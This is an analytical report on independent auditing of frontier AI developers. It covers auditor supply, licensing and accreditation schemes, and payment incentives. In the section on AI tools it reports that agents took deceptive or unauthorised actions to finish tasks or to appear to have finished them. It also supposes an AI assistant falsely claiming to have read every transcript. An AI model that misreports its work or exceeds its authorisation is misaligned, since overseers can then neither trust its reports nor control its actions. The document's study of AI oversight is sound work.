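The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) does not appear to audit any developer itself, so a company couldn't meet the Illinois requirement by hiring it. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, co-founded AVERI in 2025 and announced it in January 2026, together with the proposal for AI Assurance Levels. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes it as a think tank that is trying to make third-party auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed AVERI's vision for how others should audit in an episode of *Scaling Laws*, a podcast recorded for the legal site Lawfare.

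Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported at AVERI's launch that the institute had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff for two years. The target works out at about $464,000 per person per year, including all other costs, which gives a rough idea of what it costs to employ experts in this field.

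AVERI's donors include Halcyon Futures, Coefficient Giving, Fathom and AIUC. It accepts free use of models from frontier developers but takes no cash from them, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). The Decoder reports that some of AVERI's money came from employees of AI companies, who in Brundage's words "know where the bodies are buried". METR would have had to refuse donations from those employees.

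AVERI's other donors may matter more. Two of them, AIUC and Fathom, could benefit if auditing spreads, because AIUC sells certification and Fathom has drafted model legislation for private verifiers. This doesn't make AVERI's proposals wrong, but it is a reason to check whether people with less to gain also support them. The long list of contributors to AVERI's main paper is weaker evidence of such support than it appears, because it includes staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC.

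### How much work is coming?

The estimate below multiplies the number of developers that need outside checking by how often they need it and how many people each check takes. All three numbers are uncertain, so the estimate covers three cases. A person-year is 48 working weeks.

| | Lower case | Middle case | Upper case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Checks on each | One audit a year | Two audits a year | A permanent team |
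| Staff | 48 person-weeks per audit | Six people for four months per audit | Six people all year |
| Total per year | 6 person-years | 32 person-years | 72 person-years |

The lower case counts the six developers that signed the White House accord. It assumes one audit a year, as Illinois will require, and 48 person-weeks per audit, the size of the hypothetical audit of a biological weapons filter described earlier. The middle case adds Microsoft and Amazon, which the Illinois act may also come to cover. It assumes two audits a year, the upper end of what Brundage and colleagues suggest for slow-changing matters, and bases its staffing on Apollo's pilot at OpenAI.

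The upper case goes well beyond any current requirement. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* proposes covering the ten to twelve largest developers, including the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Those four and the other eight make twelve, and each would have a permanent team as large as METR's at Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, could also increase demand. It would give private verifiers a role in federal law, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

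If METR's 25 technical staff split their time evenly between audits and research, they would provide 12.5 person-years of audit work. If Apollo's six-person team worked only on audits, the total would be 18.5. This is three times what the lower case needs, a little over half of what the middle case needs and about a quarter of what the upper case needs. Transluce, SecureBio and others would add to the total, but not enough to fill the upper case's gap of more than 50 person-years.

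The result depends heavily on who else is on the team. In the invented audit, the two evaluators did 12 of the 48 weeks of work, and a security engineer, a lawyer, a statistician and others did the rest. If evaluators did a quarter of the work in every audit, even the upper case would need only 18 person-years from them, about what METR and Apollo could supply. Mixed teams may therefore be the quickest way to complete more audits with the few evaluators available.

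But a quarter may be too low. Chiodo argues that an audit team must match the development team role for role, and told Krywko that a role missing from the audit team "can't be audited". A developer has many technical roles, so on this view an audit would need more specialists and probably more people. The annual totals also assume that work arrives evenly, but several developers may want an audit in the same month. And the estimate doesn't cover lead auditors, who have to be able to question both an evaluator and an accountant. A dozen such people might be harder to find than 18 evaluators.

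### Adding people

Brundage and colleagues think universities have too much talent to ignore. They suggest extra training for professors, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students, who already have many of the skills and might welcome the money and experience. If 100 trained academics each gave six weeks a year, they would supply 600 person-weeks, or 12.5 person-years, as much as METR does in the estimate above. But many graduate students in machine learning hope to work for the companies they would be auditing. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this revolving-door problem but still doubt that the field can find enough disinterested auditors quickly without academics.

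Tiered roles would let people start before they are fully qualified. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors first show basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then add specialities such as biosecurity. People without a credential could still do limited jobs, such as technical analysis. This should work well for tasks that a supervisor can check, like repeating a developer's test. It would do less to ease the shortage of lead auditors, because every newcomer takes up some of a senior person's time.

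Secondments could help auditors and AI researchers learn each other's skills without changing careers. An accounting firm might lend an experienced auditor to METR for six months. The auditor would learn to follow an argument about model behaviour, while METR's researchers would learn to keep records that hold up in court. Staff seconded from AI developers would bring more inside knowledge, but they would return to an employer with an interest in the result, so it would be safer to assign them to audits of banks' or hospitals' AI than to audits of a frontier developer.

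Legal risk may also keep people out of the field. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors usually have far less money than developers, and one lawsuit could cost them much more than they earned from the audit. A small firm might sensibly turn down the most dangerous systems, where an outside check would be most useful. Brundage and colleagues suggest limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice, provided it doesn't leave both the auditor and the developer free of liability for harm. Doing this fully would probably require legislation, although a developer could promise in a contract not to retaliate over critical findings.

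### How much of the work can AI do?

AI tools could add capacity faster than any training course. METR has released Hawk, its software for running tests on a very large scale, and at least one government unit uses it. Transluce makes Docent, a tool for analysing what AI agents did. An auditor with 100,000 transcripts to read has little choice but to use such a tool.

METR also found that, at AI companies in early 2026, AI agents could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks when progress was easy to verify. They did markedly worse on tasks that called for strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an adversary. An audit needs both kinds of work. An agent could write test software or match a list of sessions against monitoring records, and a person could check a sample of the results. Deciding whether a developer has left out an important threat is much more like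 the second kind, and there may be no quick way to tell that the agent got it wrong. These findings date from the spring and newer models are stronger, so the range of work that agents do well has probably changed.

AI agents can also be dishonest. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely did deceptive or unauthorised things to finish them, or to appear to have finished. In an audit, an AI assistant might report that it had read every transcript when it had read only a tenth of them. The auditor would then have to check the assistant much as they check the company, which would use up some of the time saved. Unreliable agents already caused problems for METR and Redwood in the Hugging Face investigation.

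Auditors who use AI also have to choose whose model to use, and the strongest models belong to the companies that need auditing. An auditor who has Claude read the evidence about Claude is relying on the system whose trustworthiness is in doubt. Using a rival's model would avoid this, but the developer may object to sending its secrets to a competitor, so the auditor might need to run a slightly weaker model on a private machine.

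### When there are too few auditors

A shortage of auditors would likely make audits less thorough. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators with too little access or too few resources "may not amount to much". According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo says that OpenAI narrowed the four-month pilot, which may leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models can act against users. More staff would not have solved this. Where a developer won't open its systems, hiring and training do little, and the estimates of demand above are irrelevant.

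The other likely result is that the same few auditors examine every developer, year after year. They would get to know the systems well and could compare companies. But their blind spots would affect the whole industry, and a security breach at one auditor could expose several developers' secrets. They would also have good reason to stay on friendly terms with every developer.

METR has acknowledged this pressure. In its four-company study, any company could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its information, and METR objected to redactions only when they seemed important enough. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and each choice is defensible, but METR said it made them partly because its work depends on strong relationships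 with the companies.

Evaluators are scarce, but this hasn't given them the stronger bargaining position, because a developer that dislikes their terms can go without an evaluation. That will change in Illinois in 2028, when large developers must hire an auditor or risk a fine. Evaluators should then be able to ask for more, but a developer that can't get METR, or doesn't like its terms, could still comply by hiring an accounting firm with a couple of technical subcontractors. A shortage might therefore be hard to see from outside, because every company would still publish its audit on time, though with very little testing behind it.

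## How are AI auditors accredited, licensed or registered?

No government yet vets the firms that audit frontier AI risk reports, so a developer that wants a superficial audit can look for a firm willing to do one. Officials could prevent some of this by using accreditation, registration or licensing to decide in advance which firms are fit for the work. Firms without accreditation can usually still sell their services. Registration puts a firm on an official list, often without testing its skill. Where a licence is required, firms without one can't do the work.

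| Scheme | Who admits the auditor or certifier | Can it work without admission? | Key date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42006 | A national accreditation body | Usually | Published in 2025 |
| EU notified bodies | An authority in each member state | Not on assessments that the AI Act reserves for them | High-risk rules from December 2027 |
| California SB 813 | The state's Government Operations Agency | Yes | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
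| California AB 1405 | The same agency, by registration | Not on audits tied to state law | 1 January 2029 |
| Connecticut pilot | The Department of Consumer Protection | Yes | October 2027 to March 2031 |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | A federal centre, by licence | Not on audits that the bill would require | None yet |

### Certifying a company's management system

In many industries, companies hire a certifier to show that they manage quality or information security well. The certifier audits the company against an international standard. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, assesses the certifier by inspecting its files and watching its auditors at work. Accreditation bodies also assess each other, so that a certificate from one country is accepted in another.

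The standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards organisations published in December 2023. It covers a company's management system, the policies, responsibilities and routines that control its use of AI. The company must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose controls, check whether they work and correct what doesn't. A certificate normally lasts three years, and the certifier returns at least once a year.

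ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers. It adds AI requirements to an older standard that covers all certifiers of management systems and forbids them to certify a system after advising the company on it. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certifier must define the competence each job needs and check that its staff have it, including the person who decides whether to grant the certificate. The audit team needs to understand AI technology, how companies develop and use it, how they assess its risks and what laws apply. The standard also has rules on how long an audit should take, which makes it harder for certifiers to win clients by promising a very quick one.

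This requirement covers both audit and technical knowledge, but only the technical knowledge needed to judge a management process. An auditor can meet it without being able to attack a filter or tell whether a model is hiding an ability.

Anthropic's case shows that readers can learn little about a particular safeguard from the certificate. In January 2025 the company announced that Schellman, the firm that Desai runs, had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001. From May 2025 until April 2026, its weapons filter did not run on the contractor platforms. The certificate may still have been correct, because a company can have a sound process for assessing risks and still overlook a platform. The company also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers. And ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, so a developer could identify a serious danger, record it, accept it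 through the proper channels and keep its certificate.

AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents, has a shorter chain, because no national body stands above AIUC.

### Notified bodies in the European Union

EU law requires a private assessor, called a "notified body", to confirm that certain products, such as many medical devices, meet the rules before a company may sell them in the EU. A national authority designates each body and notifies the European Commission, which is where the name comes from. The AI Act extends this system to AI.

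A notified body must be independent of the company whose AI system it assesses, of that company's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It can't have helped design the system, and it can't offer consultancy that would compromise its independence. It needs permanent access to enough staff with technical, legal and scientific knowledge of the kind of AI it assesses. It stays fully responsible for any subcontractors' work, as Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to be. A body usually proves that it meets these requirements with an accreditation certificate, but it can submit other evidence if it doesn't have one.

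Under the AI Act, a notified body must also run adequate tests itself when it isn't satisfied with the developer's. It can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters, once other reasonable ways of checking have failed.

However, few AI systems need a notified body. The act lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking, and for most of them the company assesses itself. Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are the main exception, but even there a company can often assess itself if it fully follows the EU's official technical standards. AI inside products that already need a notified body, such as medical devices, goes through the existing procedure for those products.

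Developers of general-purpose models such as Claude answer to the Commission's AI Office, so no notified body will check a frontier risk report. The rules for designating notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but in 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone the high-risk requirements until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. They did so partly because the technical standards were late.

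### A market in verifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed letting private bodies write more of the detailed rules. In their "regulatory markets", a government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. Hadfield and Clark hope competition will produce cheaper and better ways of testing than a government department could write into rules.

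Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, has turned this into a proposal for independent verification organizations (IVOs). Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which government sets outcome-based safety standards and licensed experts compete to check whether AI systems meet them. Hadfield and Clark would require companies to buy this service, but Fathom would make it voluntary, and companies that opt in would get a trusted signal and more legal certainty.

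The first version of California's SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, would have rewarded certification with broad protection from liability. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the attorney general would have designated private certifiers, and nobody could have won damages for injuries or property damage caused by an AI model they had certified, except for intentional misconduct. In the committee's example, a company notices serious faults in a certified self-driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer.

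The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace this with a "rebuttable presumption of due care". A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified model had been careful until someone produced evidence to the contrary. Legislators later dropped the presumption too.

The Senate committee's analysis also warned of a race to the bottom. Certifiers that compete for clients have a reason to lower their standards, and the attorney general would have had no strong means of overseeing them. Fathom had told the committee that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were likely to qualify. Fathom takes no corporate donations, which removes one conflict of interest, but an organisation that hopes to become a certifier still has a stake in the rules.

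Supporters of regulatory markets reply that a private regulator that lets its clients cut corners will miss the government's targets and lose its licence, so private regulators have to compete on cost and skill instead. This could work for common harms. If certified chatbots often gave dangerous medical advice, officials could count the cases and compare private regulators.

It works much less well for catastrophes. Suppose each client of a strict verifier has a 0.5% chance of a catastrophic failure in a year, and each client of a lenient verifier has a 2% chance. Each verifier has five clients for three years, or 15 client-years. The chance of a clean record is 0.995¹⁵, or about 93%, for the strict verifier and 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%, for the lenient one. Officials would most likely see two clean records, although one verifier had allowed four times the risk. They would have to judge verifiers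 by more frequent events, such as near-misses, or by how many planted faults their auditors find.

Making the system voluntary adds another difficulty, because a company that dislikes every strict verifier can simply hire none.

### SB 813: designation without a duty to use it

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). A press release from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, describes SB 813 as a "voluntary flexible framework" that takes effect on 1 January.

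California's SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate an AI auditor as an independent verification organization (IVO), according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish application requirements and criteria, and develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The law sets no date for designating the first IVO.

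An applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it intends to use. The agency must at least consider whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks, has staff or contractors with sufficient technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from those companies at reasonable market rates if the payment doesn't depend on the results. The law does not specifically require experience in auditing or running safeguards, though the agency could add both to its criteria.

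In deciding whether to suspend or remove an IVO, the agency must consider:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in its application, audit reports or disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair its independence
- inadequate records
- lapses in cybersecurity
- other conduct that casts reasonable doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence

The cybersecurity ground makes sense for firms that hold several developers' secrets, but the agency will have to apply it carefully. METR published an account of two of its own security incidents in 2026, and it might have been tempted not to disclose them if a designation had been at stake.

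Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods and on changes to its governance and funding. It doesn't have to report what it found at the companies it assessed, so the state may not learn much about their AI.

California won't tell IVOs what counts as safe, either. Earlier versions of the bill would have created a commission to write two tiers of standards. The lower tier covered compliance with state law, and the upper tier was for systems that substantially exceeded it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). IVOs would have specialised in the upper tier. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and the tiers, according to *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), a letter from the Business Software Alliance, a trade group.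 The agency must still hold working groups to help identify standards, and their members must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. But each IVO will propose its own methods, so two of them could examine the same filter and reach different conclusions.

No company has to hire an IVO. The remaining legal benefit of hiring one is that, in a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit under a standard "identified" through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This may change very little, because courts could already consider whether a company had followed good safety standards, as the Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out when they opposed the original immunity.

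The Business Software Alliance has the opposite worry, that companies will feel obliged to buy audits in case someone sues them. It also complains, fairly, that the law does not explain how a standard becomes "identified", so a developer can't be sure which audits would help it in court. The pressure to buy audits seems less of a problem, since a voluntary scheme might have few customers without it.

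### AB 1405: a compulsory register

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same California agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs for an AI system to comply with state law. SB 53 already requires large developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks, so an audit of Anthropic's compliance with its framework would probably count. A review like METR's, which assesses whether the evidence supports a risk rating, might not count.

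Illinois audits may examine the same controls, but their auditors could arguably claim an exception under AB 1405. It exempts any audit that another statute requires if that statute becomes operative first, and the Illinois duty begins a year before California's ban on unregistered auditors.

Registration under AB 1405 is mostly paperwork, with no exam or minimum experience required. The auditor lists its certifications and the California laws under which it works, and describes its services in no more than 500 words. It also submits a standard operating procedure that lists the standards it uses and gives the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement, but auditors must display their registration numbers in their advertisements, and clients who see the number there may not see the disclaimer.

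The rules for conducting audits are stricter:

- **Competence:** the people on an audit must together have the knowledge and skills for it, including any specialised expertise.
- **Own work:** an auditor can't evaluate a system or control that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client.
- **Former employees:** a firm can't assign someone to an audit if, in the previous 12 months, that person worked for the client with material responsibility for what the firm is auditing.
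- **Future jobs:** nobody may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit.
- **Reporting:** the client receives a signed report that describes any matters the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in its access or evidence.

The hypothetical audit of a biological weapons filter included a former employee who had left the developer eight months earlier. AB 1405 might exclude him, unless a court decided that answering written questions did not count as performing the audit. An earlier version of the law also barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version restricts them only while the audit is under way, so an auditor could start discussing a job with the developer as soon as it ends.

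Auditors must keep their supporting evidence for at least ten years, and may not stop employees from reporting the firm's violations to the authorities or punish them for doing so. Members of the public can report misconduct too. The agency may then investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general, though it must first give the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. The law does not require the audit report to be published.

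Accountants are treated differently. A registered auditor with a California accounting licence or permit satisfies the independence and competence rules by following the accounting profession's own standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy. This avoids giving accountants two sets of rules, and their professional code does require competence. But the explicit requirement for specialised expertise applies directly to METR and only indirectly to an accounting firm, which is more likely to lack technical specialists.

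The fees could also favour large firms. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) records an August 2025 state estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. The final law limits annual fees to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If that cost were still $5 million and 50 auditors split all of it equally, each would owe $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a small nonprofit might decide that California audits weren't worth the fee.

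### Connecticut's pilot and Virginia's study

Connecticut's legislature has authorized a smaller pilot of Fathom's idea. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs for the pilot, which runs from October 2027 to 31 March 2031. AI companies can choose whether to take part.

Under the act, each IVO applicant chooses which harms to cover and proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, along with measurements and targets. Officials can reject a weak proposal, but a private body that hopes to attract clients will write the first definition. This gives the IVOs a larger role than Fathom does when it describes the state as setting the safety goals and the IVOs as working out how to test for them.

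The act's rules for what happens after approval are more careful. An IVO must have procedures for reassessing a model when its developer materially changes the training data, the intended use or the setting in which it operates. This resembles the validity conditions that Brundage and colleagues want. The state can remove an IVO if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent and the harm reveals a material deficiency in the IVO's methods. The second condition is reasonable, since a sound audit can't prevent every accident, but proving a deficiency could take years.

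A developer can use its verification as evidence only in private lawsuits over personal injury or property damage, and only for the risks that the state approved the IVO to check. It can't use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. This evidence rule doesn't apply to a developer that acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a required correction.

The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it begins, which may be too soon to learn much from it. Before then, the department must invite applications and approve IVOs, and the IVOs must find clients. Because disasters are rare, strict and lenient verifiers can have equally clean records, so a few clean verifications would provide little evidence about disaster risk.

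Virginia considered licensing IVOs, but legislators chose to commission a study instead. *HB797* (2026), by VPAP, a nonprofit that tracks Virginia politics, summarises a bill under which the state's information technology agency would have licensed them. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* required a legislative commission to consider whether the risks can be measured well enough, what other states are doing and what a scheme would cost. If the commission recommends a framework, it must also assess whether licensing is feasible and which agency could run it. The report was due by 1 November 2026.

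Virginia set aside $25,000 for this, according to the General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). That would pay one specialist for little more than a week at the $20,000 a week assumed for the hypothetical audit.

### A federal licence, or none

The most demanding American proposal is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released in June 2026. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license IVOs and set their qualifications, conflict-of-interest rules and standards of practice. It could also suspend or revoke their licences. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted materials and access to staff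 and records.

The IVO would check whether the developer complied with the act and whether its safety framework was adequate. Under the federal draft, unlike in Illinois, a developer could fully follow a vague framework and still receive a bad report. The IVO would need much more technical expertise to defend such a judgement, which is a good reason to vet the IVO first.

Anthropic's position has been less definite. The policy framework it published in June would require developers to use a "qualified independent evaluator", who would publish a review of the company's latest risk report. Anthropic also suggested that the government publish standards for evaluators and explore licensing them. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that the bill Anthropic later circulated in Congress did not include licensing for evaluators.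 The two documents don't strictly conflict, since the framework only suggested exploring a licence. But without a licence, the developer has more say over who counts as qualified.

Not requiring a licence has two advantages. Existing evaluators could start at once, whereas CAISI would have to write rules and process applications before the first licensed audit. Officials would also not gain power over who may criticise AI companies. Some in the White House reportedly consider the current evaluators too close to the leading developers. Officials with that view could refuse METR a licence for good reasons, or use the same argument to remove an inconvenient critic. A licensing law would therefore need published criteria and a right of appeal.

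### Credentials for individuals

A licence for a firm doesn't show that the person who signs the report knows enough. Professional associations have begun to offer credentials that could help show this. ISACA, an association for information systems auditors, introduced its Advanced in AI Audit certification in 2025. Candidates must already hold a recognised audit or accounting qualification and take an exam on AI governance, AI operations and audit techniques. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, offers a credential in AI governance that covers law and risk management and doesn't require audit experience.

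These exams can show that an auditor understands how companies build and govern AI, but not that the auditor would think to ask what a filter does when it is too overloaded to respond. The factory study by Short and colleagues found no clear effect from training in a certification scheme's rules, which gives some reason for caution.

ISACA's entry rule also keeps out many of the people the field needs most. A researcher who has spent five years attacking language models can't take the exam without qualifying in another kind of auditing. The tiers that Brundage and colleagues propose would be more flexible, because researchers and accountants could both enter at the basic level and each learn what they lacked. For lead auditors, a state could require the basic tier plus a record of supervised audits, which would test judgement better than another exam.

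In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology favoured professional certification in the long run but thought the field was not ready for it. It planned to bring together interested organisations, first to write a voluntary code of ethics and then to work on a framework of the skills that AI assurance needs.

### Is it too early to license anyone?

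The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the accounting firm EY, thinks even California's voluntary designation is premature. It argues that methods for auditing AI are still developing and vary with the system and the risk, so a state that starts approving auditors now may favour methods that turn out to be poor. Customers and courts may also trust a firm because of its official title, although the law requires no minimum experience, no record of similar work and no independent check of the firm's methods. The alliance would rather build on international standards and accreditation, and have companies assess their own high-risk systems.

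TechNet, another trade group, adds that different rules in California, Connecticut and Ohio could make companies follow incompatible versions of best practice. The European delay supports part of this argument, because the EU had rules for designating assessors before it had all the technical standards they were supposed to apply.

But waiting to set up a system for approving auditors also makes it harder to require audits. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits of large developers, and several other California bills also lost their audit requirements in the legislature. In a 2025 letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other groups wrote that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards for audits and for auditors' conduct. The committee concluded that the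 main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of a robust framework for deciding who may do them. The Business Software Alliance now opposes building such a framework, partly because California has no general audit requirement. If legislators accepted both objections, they could neither require audits nor build the framework.

Large developers in Illinois must begin hiring auditors on 1 January 2028, the same day that California's criteria for IVOs are due. An IVO designation might later help an Illinois auditor prove its "demonstrated competence", but the first auditors probably won't have one.

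As the alliance says, nobody can yet write a complete technical standard for auditing a frontier model, but much of what a licence would cover is more settled. Financial auditors and certifiers already have rules on conflicts of interest, record-keeping and responsibility for subcontractors, and security firms know how to protect clients' secrets. A state could require the same of AI auditors now and leave the choice of technical methods open.

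A licensing agency could still test technical skill directly. Accredited laboratories often have to analyse samples whose contents the organiser knows, which shows whether they get the right answer, whatever method they use. The agency could similarly give applicants a small AI system containing planted faults, such as an unfiltered route to the model, a monitor that misses some sessions and a test result that doesn't support the written conclusion. It would have to change the faults regularly, because applicants would soon learn to look for the old ones.

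## Who should choose and pay the auditor?

An auditor who can find every planted fault may still hesitate to report a real one if the company responsible decides whether to rehire them. In the client-pays model, which the Illinois act and the White House accord both allow, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues see a significant risk that auditors who compete for such contracts will become rubber stamps. They call for urgent research into other ways of paying auditors but don't recommend one, because so few have been tried and measured. The main test so far is an experiment on factory pollution in India.

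### When does a softer finding pay?

Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault and can either report it plainly or play it down. A plain report may cost the auditor the client, and a softened one may cost much more if anyone finds out. Let *p* be the chance that a harsh finding loses the client, and *V* the value of that client's future fees after the cost of the work. Let *q* be the chance that someone discovers a softened finding, and *L* what the auditor would then lose in fines, licences and other business. Softening pays when

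*p* × *V* > *q* × *L*

In a hypothetical example, a client's future fees are worth $2 million to the auditor, and an honest but harsh finding has a 40% chance of losing them, so honesty costs the auditor $800,000 on average. If the auditor softens the finding, there is a 5% chance of being discovered and losing $6 million, so softening costs $300,000 on average. The auditor is therefore $500,000 better off, on average, softening the finding.

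A ban on pay tied to results, like the one in California's SB 813, changes none of this, because an auditor on a flat fee still hopes for next year's contract. Other reforms change one term each:

| Reform | What changes | Cost of honesty | Cost of softening | Does softening still pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common fund pays, but the company still chooses | Nothing | $800,000 | $300,000 | Yes |
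| A regulator assigns the auditor | *p* falls to 5% | $100,000 | $300,000 | No |
| The auditor must leave after one more audit | *V* falls to $500,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 | No |
| A second team repeats part of the work | *q* rises to 20% | $800,000 | $1.2 million | No |
| The penalty grows | *L* rises to $10 million | $800,000 | $500,000 | Yes |

The penalty would have to exceed $16 million to work by itself, and a small evaluator couldn't pay that much. For claims about catastrophes, *q* may also be far below 5%, since a lenient auditor can go years without a disaster exposing its mistake.

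Forcing the auditor to leave may work less well than the table suggests. An auditor known for strictness could lose other clients too, especially since there are few enough frontier developers for them to share their experiences of auditors. *V* therefore includes some of those clients' fees.

The inequality also applies to evaluators who take no fees. For METR, *V* is access to future models, which it needs for its research. Brundage and colleagues describe an implicit pressure on such evaluators to avoid findings that could end their access.

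Few auditors would make this calculation deliberately. Some psychologists think auditors can be biased without it, because people who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial even when they try. If they are right, changing the incentives might achieve little, a possibility the Indian experiment tested.

### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required outside audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. Each plant hired and paid a certified auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured the pollution and reported to the state's pollution control board. The rules looked strict, since audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify an auditor for false reports.

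*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the system had largely failed. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 to carry out. Many auditors had evidently not taken all the measurements.

The economists worked with the board on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half for a new system and left the others under the old one for comparison. The new system had four parts:

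- **Assignment:** the researchers allocated an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- **Pay:** the auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool.
- **Repeat checks:** engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, typically ten days after the audit.
- **Accuracy bonus:** in the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

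Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors had reported 73% of plants just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely passed 29% of readings.

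Under the new system, false passes fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one. This is strong evidence that the incentives mattered, and that the new system hadn't simply attracted more honest firms. The new system didn't end the cheating, though. Auditors still placed 39% of particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

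The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Nearly all of the clear improvement was in water pollution. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the board saving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme polluters. The average effect also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the economists capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

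### Which part of the reform worked?

Nobody can say for certain which parts of the new system made the difference, because every plant under it got all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and argue that some parts would fail without the others. For example, if a pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants could keep looking for a lenient one. A plant could also bribe an assigned auditor if nobody repeated the auditor's measurements.

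The bonus began a year after the other changes, so there is some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling from season to season, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. The jump suggests that the bonus made auditors more accurate, but the economists didn't randomise its timing, so something else may have changed at the same time. The evidence on repeat checks is weaker still. Auditors whose work had recently been rechecked became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that checks could happen there too.

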